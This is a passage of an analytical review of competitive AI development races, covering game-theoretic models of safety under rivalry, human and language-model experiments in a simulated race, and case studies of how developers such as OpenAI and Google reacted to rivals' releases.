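Decisiveness is hard to measure, but it should be higher when researchers know how to turn effort into progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a chain reaction ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had improved enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might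 ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown was unlikely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most leading AI models are. But first place changes hands so often that a small lead today is a poor predictor of who will win. Decisiveness may be fairly low now and rise as developers near what they regard as the finish. If so, capability displays could reduce the danger in the early years and increase it near the end, when the systems are most powerful.

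*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar change over time in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, verifying what rivals are researching slows the race during development but makes its last stage unstable, when one side may try to break away.

### Missiles and satellites

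Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare their model with history. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it found that the Soviet Union had four, compared with its own 40.

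They think the Soviet bluff failed because nobody could verify it. In their model, a state that knows only that it is weak takes risks, while proof of a very large gap might have persuaded the United States to hold back. But the Air Force's belief in a large gap led to more missiles, which looks more like the behavior of Grafen's desperado than that of a follower that competes less.

The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. This was a genuine display, and the United States sped up again, launching its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States responded this way because the two countries were close in space technology. That may be right, but the United States had responded the same way to a bluff about a large gap, so the two cases can't show that either the size of the gap or the proof made the difference.

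Their examples of restraint are countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but didn't build them. The wide gap between them and the nuclear powers was public knowledge. International retaliation and access to peaceful nuclear technology also gave them reasons to stay out, so these cases don't isolate the effect of displays either.

### When the loser is dangerous too

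The analysis so far assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. But an AI developer that is behind also trains and tests powerful models, and one of those could cause an accident before the race is over.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. If the leader has a safety level of 0.91 and the follower 0.26, the chance of a disaster rises from 24% with γ = 1 to 42% with γ = 0.5, even if neither changes its behaviour.

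Both states would probably also become less careful. Each state's precautions now also protect its rival if the rival wins, so the state gets less of the benefit. When neither state knows any capabilities and enmity is 1, their safety levels fall in proportion to γ, unless precautions were already at their maximum. Sharing the danger equally would halve those levels.

This is a serious problem for the idea that displaying a large lead makes a race safer. In these models, a large gap reduces danger mainly by reassuring the leader, and a reassured leader can't make up for a reckless follower whose own experiments are dangerous.

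### People in a simulated race

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

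Only the winner risked a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 90% cap, for example, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of losing everything.

The main analysis of 338 participants supports neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered. They expected people to be safer under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose unsafe development, but it didn't.

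From the second round onwards, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time under the 10% cap, which the researchers added later, and 56% of the time under each of the two higher caps. At its main settings, an evolutionary model of the same game predicts a much sharper drop, with unsafe choices at 99%, 98% and 2% as the cap rises. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the model to people's behaviour only by adding a lot of random variation.

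They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. In a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move in the previous round was 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just been safe and was about level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were 84% higher after a rival's unsafe move.

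The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this was barely significant (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice in the game (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113).

The effect of being ahead also depended on the player's previous move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices. A simpler regression that assumed the same effect for everyone gave a small positive coefficient of 0.106, which was not significant at the 5% level. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so the effect of being ahead is hard to separate from the habits that got them there.

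If these patterns apply to AI developers, a rival's visible carelessness would matter more than the size of its lead. But the experiment didn't test whether revealing the gap makes people more careful, because every participant could always see both players' progress. A setback also harmed only the winner, so nobody had to worry about causing a disaster for everyone.

### Language models in the same race

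In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A rival's last move was the best predictor of unsafe choices for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it barely predicted those of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on its position in the race. Some models were also told how much their company's executive liked risk, and their rate of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one.

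In races between three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, leaders were unsafe 20% of the time and those in last place 33%. When the copies were given a description of a bold executive, the pattern reversed, with leaders unsafe 63% of the time and those in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that the boldest players had taken the lead by making unsafe moves. It is also hard to tell from the human data whether being ahead led to unsafe moves or resulted from them, since winners had been unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

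The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 37% of questions about the current state of a race. These results are therefore weak evidence about how AI companies would behave, though they could matter if companies let AI agents make such decisions.

### The number of developers

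More competitors usually make these races more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with public capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of a disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five. With more teams, the top two are more likely to be close in capability.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the same conclusion in a model where companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. A display that persuaded some developers to leave could therefore make the race safer, provided that the remaining ones didn't become more closely matched.

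Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but it raises the risk of disaster only when the number of companies is above a critical level. Below that level, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work as well as develop faster.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Its model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is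 an illustration and not a forecast.

Developers in Gan's model race because each wants to win the prize and counts only its own share of the losses that its speed could cause. If the total danger at a given speed stays the same, adding developers gives each a stronger reason to race. If each new developer brings its own danger, developers may each slow down a little, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

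Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common pace if they all published everything they learned about improving AI at once. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that equally capable teams are the most dangerous, since those teams can still get ahead by cutting safety, whereas nobody can get ahead if every discovery is shared immediately. A capability display shows a rival how far behind it is without closing the gap. Open-source releases also fall well short of the sharing Gan describes, because they come late and leave out some of the research.

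### What these models assume about retreat

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can choose how careful to be, but they can't leave the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model can't leave either, and point out that most countries have never started a nuclear weapons programme. The models therefore can't show whether information about a rival makes a follower give up, as it does when animals assess each other.

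Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't let the follower leave the race. Suppose we add that option, with an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3. If both teams stay, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the follower's expected payoff is 0.3. If the follower leaves for good, the leader has no rival and can be completely safe. The follower's payoff then rises to 0.5, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 1. Retreat is better for both of them, as it is for two assessors of unequal strength. With an enmity of 1, however, the follower gets nothing whether it stays or leaves.

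The leader would also need to know that the follower had left the race. If the leader took every precaution while the follower was secretly still competing, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.7, which is better than the 0.5 it would get by leaving. A leader that suspects this will keep skipping precautions even after the follower says it has left.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states use risky technologies, a follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. Strong hostility changes this. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as finding that a wider gap makes the race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high.

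Leaving the race is less attractive when there are many developers, because the others will probably race anyway. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, when the number of developers is above the critical number, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the company that does so. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

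Suppose that whoever builds AGI has a 40% chance of success, worth 1 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, and a 60% chance of causing a disaster, which means a loss of 1 for everyone. The expected value of winning the race is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a company with no rivals would do better to stop. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, a company that stays out can expect −0.6. Joining with an even chance of winning raises that to 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.4, if joining doesn't make a disaster more likely. *Strategic Preemption* uses the term "suicide region" for conditions like these, in which companies race even though they expect a loss.

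The risk of a shared disaster gives a weaker developer less reason to retreat than we might expect. In the assessor model, D counts only harm that an animal can avoid by not fighting. A stag that walks away is safe from his rival's antlers, but a developer that drops out is still exposed to whatever the others build. Dropping out protects it only to the extent that the remaining developers become more careful as a result.

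## How AI developers have reacted to each other's displays

Since late 2022, AI developers have several times done something that looked like racing harder soon after a rival's success. Five cases are well reported:

| Rival's success | What outsiders could check | Apparent reaction | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone could use it | Google declares a "code red" and moves staff to AI products | About three weeks |
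| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Anyone could use or download it | OpenAI promises to bring releases forward | One week |
| Google's Gemini 3, November 2025 | Anyone could use it | OpenAI declares a "code red" of its own | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected companies could use it, and others saw test scores | OpenAI widens access to its cybersecurity models | One week |
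| Rumoured solutions to two famous problems, September 2026 | Nothing | OpenAI sets its newest model to work on such problems | Same day |

In most of the five cases, the rival had done much of the work before the display, although the timing makes all five look like cause and effect.

### Google after ChatGPT

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within six days of its release (Carpenter, 2022, *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*). In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", which the reporters compared to pulling a fire alarm. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reassigned teams to develop and release AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, said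 that Google wanted generative AI in all its biggest services within months.

ChatGPT almost certainly caused this, but it didn't show Google that OpenAI had better technology. Google's own researchers had invented the design behind ChatGPT, and Google had already built a chatbot that could rival it, according to a passage of the Times report reproduced by beSpacific. Google held its chatbot back partly because chatbots are a poor place for advertisements.

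Pichai later gave another reason, saying that the chatbot still had "a lot of issues" and that people would not have accepted it from Google (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). ChatGPT showed that millions would use a chatbot despite its faults. Pichai says he was excited because he "knew the window had shifted" (City AM, *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*). Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

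In Hawk-Dove terms, ChatGPT raised Google's estimate of V, the value of the prize. A challenger can learn about a stag from its roar, but not how many hinds there are to win. A popular product is evidence of both its maker's strength and the size of the market, and a large market gives rivals a reason to compete.

ChatGPT apparently led Google to release Bard sooner than it otherwise would have, which counts as escalation. The difference may have been only a few months, since Pichai thinks that "in a different world" Google would have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line".

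ChatGPT may also have drawn new companies into the race. Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and DeepSeek all started in 2023. However, DeepSeek's parent company, an investment fund, was already buying AI chips before ChatGPT, so at least some of these companies might have appeared anyway.

### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the trained parameters and a paper on its methods, so rivals could check most of its claims, but not the full cost. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

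OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January. This is weak evidence that OpenAI sped up in response to R1, because it had announced the model in December, and Altman had said three days before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away.

It is even harder to link R1 to spending. One day after its release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. They could not have arranged this in a day, but if they had announced it a month later, many people would have taken it for a response to DeepSeek. Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all announced bigger investment budgets within three weeks of R1's release, and they had presumably been planning those for months.

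DeepSeek's R1 doesn't seem to have discouraged rival developers. Many investors took it as proof that good models needed less computing power than they had thought, but the largest American companies went ahead with their spending.

Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025 and immediately added to its search engine, prompted a clearer response. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, publicly confirmed the following week that the company wanted its models to improve faster in certain areas.

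The memo is good evidence that competition changed OpenAI's priorities, but not that it increased OpenAI's total effort. Altman told staff to delay other work, including advertising and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If agents are riskier than a better chatbot, the code red may have slowed some of OpenAI's more dangerous work.

Altman also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI must have done most of the work on that model before Google's release. Altman may also have been reacting to commercial pressure rather than to Gemini's test scores. According to Goldman, Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users, and OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion from investors, who would notice if ChatGPT lost ground.

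### OpenAI after Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. It gave the model only to selected companies, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. The next day, researchers at the security company Aisle found that widely available models could already detect some of the same flaws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

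A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who defend software. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, for the most thoroughly vetted users. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, called this model "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos" but admitted missing the programme's launch in February.

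That launch is the main reason for doubt. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) appeared on 5 February, two months before the Mythos announcement. One day after the announcement, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already "finalizing" a model similar to Mythos for a small group of companies. Axios later clarified that this was a separate cybersecurity product, not OpenAI's next general model. Fortune (2026) reported that the general model, known inside the company as "Spud", was also on its way and might match Mythos at finding flaws.

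OpenAI attributed the expansion to the more capable models it expected to release over the next few months, and did not mention Anthropic. The Mythos announcement may still have affected the expansion's date or size. Ding concludes that we can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and also warns against treating wider access for defenders as a sign of racing.

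OpenAI followed with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). An update on 22 June rivalled Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), so OpenAI took about 11 weeks to catch up publicly. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted that similar models would be available within weeks or months. OpenAI could therefore have caught up in that time without changing its plans.

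Ding notes that Altman dismissed the presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Whether or not that was fair, a rival that thinks a display is exaggerated has less reason to be discouraged by it.

### A rumour about mathematics

The Navier–Stokes effort is the only one of the five that the company says was prompted by news of a rival's success. OpenAI heard the rumour on 1 September 2026 and began work the same day on the unsolved Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which each carry a $1 million prize. Axios reported that Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

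OpenAI also attributes the effort to a new model, in training since 28 August, that was doing far better in tests than earlier ones. OpenAI would probably have tried the model on difficult mathematics soon even without the rumour, so the rumour explains the timing of the effort better than the decision to make it.

OpenAI made its largest commitment after a success of its own, not directly in response to the rumour. It first divided its agents among many problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. This convinced OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems, so it moved agents to it from the others.

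OpenAI was trying to match a rumoured result that did not exist. The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who were working together privately. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had actually shown that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

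The pair sped up too. They had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable, but published early when they learned that word had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop". Within about a week, a rumour had led one side to spend millions of dollars and the other to publish with less care.

The two sides still dispute what OpenAI knew. Buckmaster and Alpöge were using a method developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster says hardly anyone else was using it. The method relies on a smooth outside force, as does OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster called the similarity a "red flag", but said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their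 data and was not accusing anyone.

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he says OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, though the article describes the Navier–Stokes proof's method as similar to the pair's.

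OpenAI initially said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI accepts that the pair were the first to solve the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force.

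Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck has called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

If the pair's ideas did reach OpenAI, the leak both motivated their rival and strengthened it. Live Science reports that the mathematician Terence Tao worries researchers will now stop sharing promising ideas. AI developers might likewise become more secretive about unfinished work.

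### Companies that left the frontier

Some developers have stopped trying to build leading models. Inflection, an American start-up, had raised $1.3 billion in 2023. On 7 March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 but used only 40% as much computing for training. Twelve days later Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and two of its founders, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection turned to business customers, and its new chief executive later told TechCrunch that it was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

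GPT-4 had been available for a year by then, and Inflection claimed to have nearly matched it. It is therefore unlikely that a rival's display suddenly persuaded Inflection that it was too weak. Inflection had little revenue to pay for its next model, and Microsoft's offer gave its staff and investors an attractive way out.

Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, followed in August 2024. Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI said it would use other companies' models more. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive for a start-up to finance. The company seems to have behaved more like an animal that has reached its own limit than one that has judged its rival to be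 stronger.

But that limit depends partly on the rivals, because training a competitive model would cost far less if the leaders were not spending so much to improve theirs. The leaders' spending could have driven these companies out without any display, as a strong rival does in the cumulative assessment model.

Neither exit took much capability out of the race. Suleyman went on to lead Microsoft's work on its own models. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, whose third version alarmed OpenAI in 2025.

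Apple is a better candidate for a retreat based on assessment, because it had plenty of money and had not been bought. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini. They said Apple had evaluated the technology carefully and found that it provided "the most capable foundation".

But Apple's decision probably had little to do with a public display. It had delayed an improved version of its assistant, Siri, in 2025, so it knew its own work was going badly. In early November, about two weeks before Gemini 3 came out, Bloomberg reported that Apple was close to a deal with Google. Apple could also test other companies' models privately, and would have learned more from that than from a benchmark score. And it was choosing a supplier as much as leaving a contest, since it had never been among the developers with the strongest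 models and still makes its own devices.

None of the three cases clearly shows a developer slowing down because it saw a rival's display and concluded that its own position was weaker. A lack of money and a good offer can explain why Inflection and Character.AI slowed down. Apple compared its technology with a rival's, but it also had a profitable business that didn't depend on winning the AI race.

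### Distance from the lead

The companies that sped up, or seemed to, were mostly near the front of the race. OpenAI was the leader when DeepSeek and Gemini 3 threatened its position, and Google in 2022 had comparable technology but no comparable product. This fits Kocourek's model of a patent race, in which a leader raises its effort when a rival catches up. The companies that left the race were further behind or had less money to keep up.

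Meta doesn't fit assessment theory so neatly. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025, and by most accounts it had fallen well behind. Instead of retreating, it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new "superintelligence" group. Goldman reports that dozens of top OpenAI researchers had left for Meta's group and for a start-up, Thinking Machines.

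Apple and Meta were both very rich and both behind, but responded in opposite ways. Apple had a good alternative to racing because it could buy a model from Google and keep selling phones. Meta could also have bought a model, but its managers evidently placed a higher value on building their own. The start-ups that left the race had less income than either company. In this small sample, money and the value a company puts on the prize seem to matter at least as much as distance from the lead.

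### Why the known cases mislead

Journalists are more likely to learn that a company has sped up, for example from a leaked memo headed "code red", than that it has decided not to start a project. Suppose that displays cause 10 companies to speed up and 30 to abandon a plan. If the press learns of 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, it will report eight companies speeding up and one or two abandoning a plan. Readers would conclude that displays make rivals speed up, although three times as many companies abandoned a plan.

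This bias is probably worst for companies that never entered the race. If an investor looked at GPT-4 in 2023 and decided not to fund a competitor, the decision left no visible evidence, such as an abandoned model or staff moving to Microsoft. Yet newcomers have the most to save by believing a display and staying out.

A release soon after a rival's display may also be a coincidence, because leading developers now announce something almost constantly. Google's four releases in seven weeks in autumn 2026 amount to about one every 12 days. If a company released models at that rate and at random times, the chance of at least one release in the week after any given display by a rival would be 44%. With two such companies, each releasing independently, the chance would be 68%.

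Executives' explanations help show why a developer reacted, but executives have their own motives. Altman may have wanted investors to hear that OpenAI would answer DeepSeek quickly, and OpenAI might not want to present its security programme as a copy of Anthropic's. Among the five cases, the evidence that the display caused the reaction is strongest for ChatGPT, Gemini 3 and Navier–Stokes, and weakest for Mythos. Even in the strong cases, the visible effect was on priorities, release dates or a few days of computing. None of these cases shows that a display led a developer to train a much larger model than it had planned.

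### What a proper test would need

To tell whether a developer was reacting to a rival's display or following an existing plan, researchers would need to see the plan. Ding suggests comparing the dates of the developer's actions with the computing and release schedules it had before the display. AI developers keep these schedules confidential, so a regulator or an independent body with legal access would probably have to collect them.

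Suppose a developer had planned eight weeks of safety testing for a model and cut it to five after a rival's announcement. If its models usually lose one week of testing to ordinary delays, the announcement might explain two of the three lost weeks. A researcher would need many such cases, with each schedule recorded before the announcement, because managers may later remember their plans differently.

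The data would also have to include projects that companies cancelled or never began. Zhang's study of drug companies was possible because data on individual drug projects existed. A similar confidential register for AI could list large training runs when a company first budgets for them, with their planned size, start date and safety tests. If a company cancelled a run after a display, the register would show it.

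Researchers could then compare how companies with similar resources, but at different distances from the leader, reacted to surprising displays. Companies may change their plans months before a result that everyone expects, so the result would seem to have no effect when it appears. Earlier forecasts would help to identify which displays were surprising.

Researchers studying safety warnings need another kind of record, because laboratories choose which dangers to report. Ding proposes that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep confidential logs of compulsory tests, which researchers could compare with the warnings that laboratories publish voluntarily. Researchers could also learn from a legal change from voluntary to compulsory reporting, if the change were unrelated to technical progress. But laboratories might respond by running different tests, which would make the reports from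 before and after the change hard to compare.

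## Showing restraint instead of strength

A developer could also try to influence its rivals by showing that it is holding back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be "very hard". If both meant what they said, each needed evidence that the others would stop, and a display of strength would not have helped either of them.

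*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes these remarks and models the problem behind them. Unlike the patent races in the 1983 paper on leapfrogging, which Drew Fudenberg co-wrote, this race has no finish line, and the race itself creates the danger.

### When two rivals would stop

In the model, two companies each advance their technology by one level a year until they stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. While either company is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The rate at which it strikes is called the hazard. Once both have stopped, the disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

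A company that advances a little further raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing them all. It should therefore continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the probability of that loss. How impatient the company is makes no difference, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits.

Suppose a company at level x with a rival at level y has a log profit of

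2 log(1 + x) − log(1 + y),

and the hazard is 0.1 a year. Advancing then raises its profit at a rate of 2/(1 + x), which is 40% a year at level 4 and 20% at level 9. The rate falls to the hazard when 2/(1 + x) = 0.1, or x = 19. Beyond level 19, a company would do better to stop even if its rival stayed where it was.

If one company stops at 19, the other sees this and stops too, because it no longer gains by going on alone. If one stopped below 19, its rival would carry on alone. So both continue to 19 and stop there. In other examples, a rival's progress makes a company's own next step more valuable, and the race can end anywhere between the level at which a monopolist would stop and the limit for two equal rivals.

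With a hazard of 0.1, the chance of a disaster before the companies reach this limit, level 19, is 85%. If they could make a binding agreement on a joint limit, they would choose level 9, where another step would raise each company's profit by 20% a year through its own progress and lower it by 10% through its rival's. The chance of a disaster would still be 59%. The companies accept this risk because the model counts only their profits, so those are the most they can lose in a disaster.

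The result also depends on the danger ending when the race does. If the technology stays dangerous after both companies stop, stopping protects them only from further increases in the hazard, so a constant hazard of 0.1 or higher would never make them stop. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to having "nothing left to lose", which is also how Grafen described an intruder without a territory.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

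Both companies stop at the limit because each can see at once what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In their main example, the hazard is so high that both companies would want to stop immediately if they could be sure of each other. It is 1 a year, so a disaster would strike after one year on average. The table gives a company's prospects in years of its current profit, using their formulas and an average delay of one month:

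| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Its rival stops, and the company stops when it hears | 9.6 |
| It stops, and its rival stops when it hears | 9.1 |
| Both race until disaster strikes | 1.2 |
| It stops, and its rival never does | 0.7 |

Each company would rather stop second, because the second to stop gains a small lead before it learns that the other has stopped. The result is a war of attrition like Maynard Smith's, in which each waits for the other to give in. The wait should be short, because each company loses about 7.5 a year while both keep racing, and the 0.5 it gains by stopping second is less than it loses in a month. The two could race forever only if the news took more than 15 years on average to arrive.

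Doubt about the rival does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that some companies would never stop, whatever the danger, and that neither company knows which kind its rival is. If news takes two years on average, the outcome in their example depends on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- Below about 9%, both companies race until disaster strikes, even if both were in fact willing to stop.
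- Between 9% and 17%, they can stop together at an agreed time, but racing forever is also stable.
- Above 17%, a company does better to stop first than to race forever. At 50%, the chance that two willing companies never stop is at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, a company would race unless it saw at least a 38% chance that its rival was willing to stop.

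We might expect faster news to help at every level of trust, but it doesn't. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

| Average time before a rival learns of a stop | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both stop at an agreed time, or both race until disaster |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can be worthwhile, so the race may end |

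An agreement to stop at the same moment works only if neither company prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop. When news is slow, keeping going is dangerous, so companies stick to the agreement. Faster news makes it safer to continue until the other stops, and the agreement breaks down. Faster news also rewards a company that stops first, because its rival follows sooner, but this reward is large enough to justify stopping first only when the average delay is below seven months.

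So developers that distrust each other could be worse off with better information, unless it arrives fast enough. The model also has only two companies, and a developer with several rivals would find it harder to trust that they were all willing to stop.

### Keeping pace with safety research

A company that stops for good gives up a great deal, but the companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can slow down, pause and restart at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

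A company's profit grows by a factor of e^α for each level it gains and shrinks by a factor of e^β for each level its rival gains. A company that races gains 1 − g more levels a year than one that paces. If both race, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year than if both pace. If the hazard is below this figure, both do better racing together than pacing together, and permanent pacing is impossible.

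If a company slows down while its rival races regardless, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α a year. When the hazard is above that figure, the company still gains by slowing down for a while, so racing all the time is no longer stable. When the hazard is between the two figures, a company paces or races depending on which it expects its rival to do.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, their payoffs are:

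| Hazard when ahead of safety research | Both pace | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both companies prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up.

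Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.45, which leads to a race when g is 0.5, would then be high enough to sustain pacing. A higher hazard also makes restraint easier, so a developer could do more to slow its rivals by convincing them that the technology is dangerous than by convincing them of its own lead.

### When the leader waits

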